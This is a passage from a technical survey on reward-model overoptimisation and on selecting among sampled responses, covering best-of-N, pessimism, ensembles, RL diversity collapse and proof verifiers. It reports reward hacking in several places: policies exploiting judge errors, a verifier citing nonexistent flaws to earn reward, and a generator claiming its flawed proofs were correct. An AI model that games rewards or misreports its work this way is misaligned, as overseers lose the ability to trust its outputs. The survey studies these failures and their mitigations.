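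The weight grows linearly with the score, not exponentially as in the ideal RLHF policy. With β at 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, a perfect score can make a response at most 21 times as likely as before. The misleading response that the policy generates once in 10,000 attempts would therefore appear at most 0.21% of the time, however many samples the system drew.

In the researchers' analysis, this method achieves the best possible guarantee. When C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the bound on the shortfall drops from about 0.1 to 0.03, while the number of samples needed rises from about 100 to 320. Drawing more samples than that can't make the result worse than the guarantee.

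In practice, the improvement depended on the reward model. The table shows the change in accuracy, relative to a single response, when Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated up to 8,192 responses to each GSM8K question.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
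| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but made little difference with the better ones. Many of the differences across the three benchmarks weren't statistically significant, and the researchers chose the best β for each case. They suggest that questions with right-or-wrong answers favour best-of-N, because it can come close to the best guarantee on them if N is well chosen. Pessimism might help more with proofs or essays, where quality varies by degree, but the main experiments didn't test either.

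### Penalising unusual responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this kind of pessimism is too conservative because its cap applies equally to responses with inflated scores and those with deserved ones. If the policy writes a brilliant solution once in 10,000 attempts, that solution will also appear at most 0.21% of the time. Block also helped develop the method they criticize.

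Their alternative, called caution, lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's hidden states on ordinary responses from the policy. The predictor should do this well for familiar kinds of response and badly for strange ones, so its error serves as a warning. At test time the system picks the response with the highest

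adjusted score = score − λ · prediction error

An unusual response can still win if its score is high enough to outweigh the penalty. This penalty reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations unfamiliar to a predictor.

The team tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and the OASST reward model. The predictor learned only from responses to GSM8K training questions. The table shows accuracy with 512 samples:

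| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented the decline and also raised the highest accuracy reached at any N from 79.3% to 82.6%. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty limited the harm from a bad reward model, but the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking response.

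Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a wrong answer to a laundry question first out of 1,000 responses. The answer was long and didn't use the required format, and Caution moved it down to 996th. A predictor trained on responses that mostly follow a format will penalise those that don't. This helps on a benchmark where the answer has to be extracted from the response, but it is weaker evidence that Caution detects bad reasoning.

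Scoring with caution requires two extra passes per response, which together use about as much compute as running the reward model. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's hidden states more accurately but selected worse answers, probably because it also became good at reproducing the hidden states of strange responses. Predicting the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden states worked much less well.

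Caution only partly addresses the complaint about pessimism. A correct solution that uses a rare method may look as unfamiliar as a misleading one, and these tests didn't measure how often the penalty rejects correct solutions of this kind.

### Which training remedies carry over

The usual safeguard in RLHF is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but it didn't improve the true reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although the team warned that this might depend on the training settings. In best-of-N, the number of samples already limits the KL divergence, so choosing N is equivalent to early stopping.

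Early stopping needs a measurement that doesn't come from the reward model. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the policies with weaker limits on KL divergence did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The decline was hard to see in the training loss or in how accurately the trained policies predicted preferences. Hedging at test time also needs some true scores to find the point where results peak.

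Ensembles, which combine several reward models, work for both uses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. Only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data differed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose the five models score two responses as follows:

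| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The average favours response A because of one inflated score, while the other two rules favour B.

Best-of-N showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples when it used the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models or penalised variance among their scores. Averaging the scores still led to a decline in true reward when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those labels, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over a typical single reward model.

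With PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated the rest, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required β = 0.2, and the policy improved considerably less. The ensemble was therefore enough on its own for best-of-N but had to be combined with a KL penalty for PPO, which can move the policy much further from the responses the reward models were trained on.

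An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to run as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute by giving one reward model three scoring layers. PPO training with this model reached a true reward similar to that reached with three separate models. In either design, separate models or scoring layers built from the same pretrained network and the same data may all overrate the same response, and then neither the lowest score nor the variance reveals the error.

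Huang and colleagues adapted pessimism for test time from a training method that replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which rises much faster when a response becomes far more likely than it was before training. Caution could in principle supply a training reward too, but Yu and colleagues tested it only for selecting responses. If it were used in training, the policy could learn to write responses that exploit errors in both the predictor and the reward model.

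Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain is

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, two stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. This assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which the team tested.

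Best-of-N keeps the policy fixed and selects its rare responses with very high scores, which a random sample of training pairs mostly misses. Having people label the selected responses, as Stiennon and colleagues did with some of their summaries, adds examples of the reward model's mistakes to its training data.

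## Does selection still help after training on the same reward model?

Selecting responses with a reward model can still improve the results of a policy trained on that reward model, but probably by less than before training. Training makes the policy's responses more alike, which leaves fewer real differences to choose between. It can also teach the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which selection with the same reward model can't correct. Two experiments that each used one reward model for both training and selection seem to conflict on how much selection adds, partly because they measured different things.

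### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions by browsing the web. The model ran searches, followed links, quoted passages and wrote an answer with references. It learned this from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Labellers then compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons.

The team used the reward model for both training and selection with the largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters. After PPO training, people preferred its answers to those of the original policy 58% of the time. When the reward model instead selected the best of 64 answers from the original policy, people preferred the selected answer 68% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little improvement over best-of-n alone, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its final models.

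The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough idea of how far the combined gain fell short of the sum of the separate gains. A win rate of 58% corresponds to a score gap of 0.32, and 68% to 0.75. If the gains had added up, the combined system would have scored 1.07 points above the original policy and won about 75% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shortfall, though they didn't test them separately. Both methods optimise the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimise, especially with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lowers the policy's entropy, making its outputs less varied, so drawing extra samples explores less.

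They also discuss why training did worse than selection on its own. With best-of-64, the model could visit many more websites, and the reward model could judge the results afterwards. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers from policies that hadn't been through reinforcement learning, which may have made it harder to exploit by selection than by training. The PPO run moved the policy much further, to a KL divergence of about 12 nats, while best-of-64 can't exceed 3.2 nats.

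This experiment mainly measured what training adds to selection, but a user with an already trained policy needs to know what selection adds to training. If the combined system matched best-of-64 alone, it was 0.43 points ahead of the trained policy without selection, which corresponds to a win rate of about 61%. On this rough estimate, selection still helped after training, but only a little over half as much as before.

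### InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward

Zang and colleagues measured a clear gain from adding selection to a trained policy. Their reward model has 7 billion parameters and scores responses to text, images and video. They built it from InternLM-XComposer2.5, a vision-language model, by replacing the last layer with one that turns the average of the hidden states into a score. They then trained it on preference pairs, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. GPT-4o judged some of these pairs, and programs labelled others by comparing responses with known answers.

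The policy and the reward model started from the same vision-language model, which Malik and colleagues' results suggest is good for training. The team trained the policy with PPO, mostly on chat and instruction-following prompts, then used the same reward model to choose the best of four responses.

| Policy | Average tokens | WildVision | MIA | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | not given | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
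| After PPO | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| After PPO, with best-of-4 | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |
| After PPO with a judge trained without the length filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |

On WildVision, which uses prompts submitted by real users, training added 37.1 points and selection added another 3.1. On MIA, which tests how well a model follows instructions, training added 3.6 points and selection another 3.3.

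The last row comes from a test of length bias. The team had removed pairs from the preference data in which the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one, so that the judge wouldn't learn to reward length. Without this filter, the trained policy wrote responses about a third longer and scored higher on all four benchmarks. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the benchmarks' use of language models such as GPT-4o as graders, which tend to favour long responses even when the extra detail doesn't help the user. The team kept the filter despite the lower scores.

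Length probably explains little of the gain from best-of-4, which added only nine tokens on average. If 87 extra tokens add 3.0 points on MIA, nine would add about 0.3. But a grader that rewards length may also reward other superficial features, such as headings or a confident tone. Since GPT-4o also labelled some of the judge's training data, the judge may have learned some of the graders' biases. People graded the WebGPT comparisons, so those results don't have this problem.

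Zang and colleagues don't report best-of-4 results for the policy before PPO, so their experiment can't show whether training reduced the benefit of selection. Their results are compatible with WebGPT's. In both cases, selection seems to have improved a policy that had already been trained on the reward model used for selection.

### Less variety to choose from

When scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain from best-of-16 is 1.77 times the standard deviation of the policy's scores. Suppose a policy's scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so best-of-16 has an expected score of 1.77. Suppose training then raises the average to 1 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.4. The expected score from best-of-16 is now 1 + 1.77 × 0.4, or 1.71. A typical response scores one point higher after training, but a user who always picks the best of 16 would get a slightly higher score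 on average from the original policy.

The same thing can happen with right-or-wrong answers. Suppose a policy answers question A correctly 30% of the time and question B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average accuracy of a single answer rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 samples per question, average coverage falls from 96% to 50%, because the trained policy never solves question B.

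*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. It compared policies before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the result. The trained policies solved more problems when given few samples per problem, but the original policies overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after it when allowed 128 attempts at each.

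In one training run, single-answer accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved by at least one of 256 samples fell steadily. On Minerva, training a 7-billion-parameter model increased both the number of problems it nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

A policy can reach the right answer by luck, and more samples make this more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each policy solved. The original policy had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained policy for 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses don't account for the original policy's wider coverage.

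When the team raised the trained policy's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the original policy's, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Drawing 32 responses per training prompt instead of eight also helped only a little.

The usual KL penalty isn't a dependable fix either. In the same study, a small penalty left single-answer accuracy about the same but made coverage with 128 samples much lower. By contrast, *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on models with up to a trillion parameters, reports that a KL penalty was necessary to keep the policy's outputs varied. Without the penalty, a 104-billion-parameter model's entropy collapsed and its reward eventually crashed. *Ring-Zero* used a much smaller penalty than the other study and updated the reference model every 400 steps, which may partly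 explain the different result.

### Does the narrowing have to happen?

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new reasoning abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the measurements but dispute this conclusion. They argue that models do learn to solve new problems, but that too much training on problems they can already solve hides the gain.

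Their argument starts from the coverage formula for k samples, 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benefit of a small increase in p, the chance that one answer is correct, is

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

If a policy solves a problem one time in eight, the chance that 256 samples are all wrong is less than one in a trillion, so more training on that problem can't noticeably raise coverage with 256 samples. The training can still make the policy favour a few familiar solutions, and this preference may carry over to harder problems.

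How useful the training is depends on how many samples the developer plans to draw. For k = 4, the benefit at p = 1/8 is 2.7, and raising p from 1/8 to 1/2 increases coverage from 41% to 94%. Training that is useless or harmful for a system that draws 256 samples can therefore be very useful for best-of-4.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems for 20 passes through the data. By the end, 64.3% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight, up from 16.0%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

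The team also tracked problems that the original policy had failed in all 256 attempts. The policy became able to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it could solve before. Training only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples raised coverage with 256 samples above the original policy's on difficult benchmarks. When all eight answers are wrong, a policy can learn only by making them less likely, and under standard GRPO it learns nothing.

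This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow what a policy can solve. But a problem that goes unsolved in 256 attempts may still have a small chance of being solved, so the experiment doesn't prove that the policy gained an entirely new ability. The distinction matters little for selection, because a solution that appears once in 10,000 samples will almost never appear among 16.

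The effect of reinforcement learning on coverage may also depend on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly lowered coverage with 32 samples when it followed supervised training on worked solutions. It raised both single-answer accuracy and coverage when applied directly to a model that hadn't seen those solutions. The researchers suggest that a model already trained on solutions to the same questions mostly refines what it knows, while a model that hasn't seen them has to explore.

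*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should encourage variety on prompts near the limit of the policy's ability, but let the policy settle on one answer for easy prompts. Chen and colleagues take a similar approach with a method that estimates how much each problem can still add to coverage and concentrates training on the problems that can add the most. It improved average coverage across a wide range of sample sizes.

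Ordinary training may make it more likely that a modest number of samples includes a correct answer to select. In a November 2026 test on Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training raised single-answer accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and coverage with four to 16 samples by about 4.8 points. Coverage fell only with 64 samples, from 66.7% to 63.3%. A developer using best-of-8 would have had a correct answer to select on more problems after training. Someone drawing hundreds of samples might do better with an earlier checkpoint, if the judge can find the rare correct answers.

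### Errors that selection can't catch

If training made the policy's outputs less varied, selecting among them would help less, even with a perfect reward model. A learned reward model adds another problem, because the policy may have learned to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Suppose a judge always scores summaries that contain a confident but unsupported claim above those that don't. Best-of-4 selection with this judge returns a summary with such a claim whenever at least one of the four samples contains one. Before training, 5% of the policy's summaries contain such a claim, and best-of-4 returns one of them 19% of the time. After training on the same judge, 80% contain one, and best-of-4 returns one of them 99.84% of the time.

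Real errors are rarely this consistent, and the judge may still score other differences between the summaries correctly. But training tends to fix the faults that the judge can detect and leave the rest. Differences in score among the trained policy's responses may therefore depend more on the judge's errors and less on quality. Selection would then raise true reward less than before training, even if it raised proxy reward by the same amount.

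Nakano and colleagues tried to evaluate their policies with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, instead of human graders. It predicted human preferences well, except when they had optimised the policy with reinforcement learning. Training on different data was not enough to make the second model reliable on that policy's answers.

### Training for the best of N

If a developer plans to select from N responses, training can aim for the best of those N instead of the average. The objective becomes

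E[highest r(x, y) among N responses] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Choosing the best of several samples can reverse which policy is better. Suppose one policy always scores 5, while another scores 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 5 compared with 1. But with 16 samples, the second has an 81% chance of producing at least one 10, so its expected best score is 8.1.

Nakano and colleagues suggested this kind of objective for future research. In 2024, Chow and colleagues introduced training methods for it in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. According to Li and colleagues, the reinforcement learning version draws a set of responses, reinforces the one the reward model ranks highest, and uses other samples to correct for how likely that response was to rank first.

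The difficulty is the number of samples. Computing the objective directly for best-of-128 takes at least 128 responses to every training prompt, and training has to cover thousands of prompts. In *What should post-training optimize?*, published in May 2026, Li and colleagues avoid this by predicting the best of many samples from a smaller group. Their method, tail extrapolation, assumes that the highest scores for a prompt follow the upper part of a normal distribution. For each prompt:

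1. The policy writes a small group of responses, 64 in the main experiments, and the reward model scores them.
2. The method takes the top quarter and calculates the average μ and standard deviation σ of their scores.
3. It predicts the expected best-of-N score as μ + c · σ, where c depends on N and on the share of responses used. For N = 128 and a top quarter, c is about 2.7.
4. It gives each response credit according to how much making that response more likely would raise the prediction.

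If the top 16 of 64 scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted best-of-128 score is 10.7, although the policy never drew 128 responses. The credit for a response with score u is proportional to

(u − r) + (c / 2σ) · [(u − μ)² − (r − μ)²]

Here r is the lowest score in the top quarter. If r is 6.8, a response that scores 9 gets a credit of about 1.6, and one that scores 10 gets about 6.6. A response that scores 8 would get a negative value, so the method gives it 0, the same as responses outside the top quarter. The method then subtracts the group's average credit, so the lower-scoring responses become less likely. Ordinary training would give a score of 10 only slightly more credit than a score of 9.

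The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using several methods, each with 64 responses per prompt. The same reward model supplied the training signal, selected the responses and produced the scores in the table, which are averages over 250 new prompts.

| Training method | One response | Best-of-16 | Best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 |
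| GRPO with the division | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 |
| Chow and colleagues' method | −1.72 | 8.18 | 12.01 |
| Tail extrapolation | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 |

Tail extrapolation raised the best-of-128 score by 1.57 points over the version of GRPO in the first row. But standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, already gains 0.97 of those points, so the fair measure of tail extrapolation is the remaining 0.6. The test also put Chow and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because the researchers split the 64 responses between choosing a winner and making the correction.

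These scores are proxy rewards, so the team also had DeepSeek-V4 Pro compare the selected responses. It preferred responses from tail extrapolation to those from the first version of GRPO 60.8% of the time, and to those from GRPO with the division 54.4% of the time. The second result, 136 of 250, could easily be chance. Responses from tail extrapolation were slightly shorter on average, so a bias toward longer responses doesn't explain the preference.

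Tail extrapolation raised scores by a similar amount at every N, including a single response. Going from one response to the best of 128 added 13.1 points with tail extrapolation and 13.3 with the first version of GRPO, so the method doesn't seem to work by preserving variety.

With only 16 responses per prompt in training, the method still raised the best-of-512 score by 0.87 points over GRPO with the same group size. Predicting too far beyond the group size reduced the gain. With groups of 64, setting N to 512 in the training formula improved best-of-512 by 0.46 points, compared with 1.52 when N was 128. The researchers attribute this to the noise in estimates from a small group.

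The method assumes that rewards have an upper tail to extrapolate. Right-or-wrong rewards don't, and the researchers leave that case for later work. The method also doesn't correct the judge's errors. It may even make an unreliable judge easier to exploit, because it gives most credit to the highest scores, where overrated responses tend to collect.

### A separate judge for selection

A developer can train the policy with one judge and select with another. In the summary example, suppose the second judge detects unsupported claims and scores summaries without them higher. Even if 80% of the trained policy's summaries contain such a claim, best-of-4 would return one without it 59% of the time, compared with 0.16% when the first judge selects.

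Selecting with a different judge from the one used in training helps only if the two make different mistakes. Reward models with the same starting model and training method may overrate the same responses, as the models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles could. WebGPT's second reward model was trained on separate data but still became less reliable after reinforcement learning. Judges built from different pretrained models, or a learned judge and a program that checks facts, are more likely to make different mistakes.

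Training and selection have different needs, which makes it easier to use a separate judge for each. Malik and colleagues found that judges from a different lineage than the policy could select well but train poorly. A developer could train with a judge from the policy's own lineage and keep the outside judge for selection, where the mismatch does less harm. By the same reasoning, after best-of-N distillation, which trains a policy to imitate selection, a developer might use yet another judge to select among the distilled policy's responses.

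The main drawback of splitting a set of comparisons in half to train two reward models is that each has less data to learn from. In the WebGPT experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, so halving the data might lower each model's accuracy by about that much. The loss may be worth accepting if the second model catches errors the policy learned from the first.

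A separate judge is also useful for measurement. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the separate judge's scores stall, the policy may be exploiting the training judge. But once developers use the separate judge to choose responses, they need another measure, such as human ratings, to evaluate the results.

None of the experiments above compares the training judge with an independent one on the same trained policy. That comparison would show directly how much of the lost gain comes from shared errors. If an independent judge of similar accuracy selected much better outputs, shared errors would be the main cause. If both judges did equally badly, loss of variety would be the more likely explanation.

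### Retraining the judge on the new policy

Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on comparisons of the trained policy's responses before using it to select. These comparisons expose the reward model's mistakes and train it to distinguish between responses that are all fairly good. Its earlier training may have included few such comparisons.

Human labelling makes this slow. Each WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes, because labellers had to check whether the references supported each claim. At that rate, the 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model would take about 2,700 hours, and every new version of the policy would need more. Nakano and colleagues saved some labour by reusing evaluation comparisons for training, with answers from policies of various sizes and training methods.

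### DeepSeekMath-V2

In mathematics, DeepSeek has largely automated the process. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write and check proofs. The usual verifiable reward doesn't work for this, because a proof has no short final answer to compare with a known one, and a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. The team's verifier, a generative reward model, reads a proof, lists its problems, and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

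Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and reinforcement learning trained the verifier to match their scores. However, the verifier could get full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly while citing problems that did not exist. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified the score. Adding this check to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, without reducing the accuracy of its scores.

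The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. At first, the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The team had it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment earns full marks only if its score matches the verifier's and the problems it lists are real.

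| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognises that it is correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Wrongly claims a fatal flaw | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Describes the flaw accurately | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Claims that it is correct | 0 |

Admitting a flaw therefore earns more than hiding it, and the best strategy is to find the flaw and repair it before finishing.

As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with subtler errors, which the verifier could miss in a single reading. These proofs are the examples the verifier most needs to learn from, but they are also the hardest for people to label. The team labelled them with extra computation:

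1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the problem is real, and a majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported problem survives the check, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to human experts or are left out.

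Repeated checking finds errors that one reading would miss. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 independent ones have a 97% chance. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of reporting a false error in a correct proof, 16 have a 56% chance of reporting at least one. The meta-verifier is therefore essential for confirming reported errors, which is easier than finding them.

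In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones, and the team found that they agreed well with experts' judgements. Each round first improved the verifier, then used it as the starting point for training the generator. The verifier therefore kept learning from the kinds of proof that the current generator wrote, including flawed ones it had scored too highly.

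The final model used the same judging ability at test time to revise and select proofs. For a hard problem, it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In each round, it kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and chose eight analyses of each, preferably ones that reported problems. It then wrote a revised proof from each analysis, which could produce 512 new proofs. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

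Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and when it failed, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proof. After several rounds of training on this kind of judgement, the policy still could not always get flawed proofs past it.

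Shao and colleagues measured selection more directly on problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist. The model made 32 attempts at each problem and chose the one it had given the highest score. The chosen proofs were marked much higher than the average attempt, but the final verifier did the marking, so errors that both it and the generator miss wouldn't show up. The expert grades avoid this problem, but they don't separate the effect of selection from that of repeated revision. A run with a fixed verifier would show how much the retraining contributed, but Shao and colleagues didn't report one.

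The method depends on errors that another reader can confirm. A proof either has a gap or it doesn't, so extra checking brings the label closer to the truth. Extra checking of the flea post summaries could show whether they describe Comfortis correctly, but not how much weight to give the owner's worry. DeepSeek-V4 uses rubrics when it judges its own outputs on tasks like this.

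## What changes with images and video?

A vision-language model takes in a picture or video and replies in text, so developers can still use voting, best-of-N and step scores if the judge can use the picture too. An image generator gives no final answer for a program to count in a vote, and most don't produce tokens, so selection and reinforcement learning both need new methods.

### Why judges of images lagged behind

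Preference data is mostly text. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used 400,000 text comparisons from a public collection of about a million, but only 20,000 comparisons with images or video. They consider labeling huge new sets of multimodal comparisons prohibitively expensive, and describe video preference data as scarce and noisy. *Omni-Reward*, which first appeared in October 2025, finds that most reward models focus on text and images, with little support for video or audio.

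A judge can also learn to ignore the image. Suppose a user asks what colour a kayaker is wearing. One response describes a red jacket in a fluent paragraph, and the other just says "Yellow", which is correct. If the better-written response is usually the right one in the training pairs, a judge can predict most of the labellers' choices from the text alone, and it will prefer the red jacket answer here. Training pairs that differ only in a visual detail, like the altered captions Li and colleagues used, make this shortcut useless. Developers can also test whether a judge uses the image by replacing it with an unrelated one and checking how much the scores change.

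Ordinary vision-language models were poor judges of visual reasoning in early 2025. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had people label almost 27,000 steps in solutions to questions about images. InternVL2.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, classified most of the steps as correct. Its F1 score was 76.8 for correct steps but 19.2 for incorrect ones, and the average of 48.0 was below the 50.0 expected from guessing. When the model chose the best of eight of its own solutions, its accuracy over seven benchmarks was 33.2%, compared with 33.0% for a random choice.

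### VisualPRM

Wang, Gao and colleagues then built VisualPRM, a process reward model with 8 billion parameters. For its training data, InternVL2.5 models wrote four solutions to each question about an image, with at most 12 steps each. The researchers labelled each step by the usual method of sampling continuations, and counted it as correct if at least one of 16 reached the known answer.

The dataset has about 400,000 solutions and 2 million steps, which implies roughly 32 million continuations, or 16 per step. The labels are lenient, since 16 random guesses at a multiple-choice question would almost always include the right answer. Only about 10% of the steps were labelled incorrect, compared with about 32% of the steps with a clear verdict in the set that people labelled, although that set had different questions and solutions. Even so, requiring a higher success rate for a "correct" label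 made the judge worse.

The researchers also tried labelling each step by whether it raised the success rate of the continuations. This worked less well, probably because the estimates are noisy. If nine continuations succeed when started before a step and eight when started after it, the difference may be chance.

VisualPRM reads the image, the question and the solution, and gives each step a probability of being correct. The average over the steps is the solution's score. The table shows average accuracy on the seven benchmarks, five of which test mathematics:

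| Policy | One answer | Best-of-8 with VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6, 8 billion parameters | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 41.4% | 45.1% |
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion | 32.8% | 41.2% |
| InternVL2.5, 26 billion | 36.9% | 45.8% |
| InternVL2.5, 38 billion | 44.4% | 50.7% |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion | 46.0% | 51.9% |

The judge helped even a policy almost ten times its size. When the judge selected from its answers, the 26-billion-parameter policy nearly matched a single answer from the largest policy.

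For the smallest InternVL policy, VisualPRM beat a majority vote by 2.4 points with eight samples and by 3.1 points with 128. It beat an outcome model trained on nearly the same data by 1.5 and 4.3 points at the same sample counts. The outcome model did worse with 128 samples than with 64, a sign of overoptimisation. VisualPRM's lead over the outcome model fits Lee and colleagues' results for scalar judges in mathematics.

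### Judges that reason before choosing

VisualPRM outputs scores without writing an evaluation. *VRPRM* (2025) introduced a visual process reward model that learns through reinforcement learning to reason in text before scoring. Other teams trained generative judges to compare whole responses.

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to analyse two responses to a question about an image and name the better one. The judge first learned to imitate analyses that GPT-4o had written for 200,000 preference pairs. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on the harder pairs, on which GPT-4o had failed at least once.

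At first, the judge sometimes argued that Response 2 was better and then chose Response 1. When Response 1 was the right choice, training reinforced this mismatch. The team therefore had a second model check whether the analysis supported the choice, and changed the reward to

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term on the right is 1 or 0. When the format is correct, a right choice earns 2 if the analysis is consistent and 1.5 if it isn't, while a wrong choice earns 0.5 either way. The judge therefore can't make up for a wrong choice by being consistent.

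Normalising the rewards caused problems late in training, when nearly every choice was right. In a batch with 255 right choices and one wrong one, the wrong choice gets a normalised reward of about −16, which is large enough to destabilise training. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues ignore any value more than three standard deviations from the average.

The judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, averaged over the benchmark's categories, rises from 71.4% to 76.4% when it judges each pair 15 times and takes a majority vote. The scalar judge that Zang and colleagues trained on more than a million examples scored 70.0% on the same measure. The researchers report that at least one of the 15 judgements was right for almost every pair, and take this as a sign of untapped potential, but 15 random guesses between two options would almost always include the right one too.

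MSRL, short for multi-stage reinforcement learning, deals with the shortage of multimodal data by teaching the judge mostly from text:

1. The judge learns to reason about preferences from the 400,000 text comparisons. The part that processes images stays unchanged.
2. It practises on 20,000 multimodal comparisons in which GPT-5's captions replace the images and videos. It then learns to write a caption and an analysis from the original image or video.
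3. It finishes with reinforcement learning on 20,000 comparisons that include the images and videos themselves.

The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a similar judge trained only on the multimodal data. On video, its accuracy at comparing generated clips rose from 68.3% to 81.4% on one benchmark, and its accuracy at comparing answers about videos rose from 80.6% to 85.5%.

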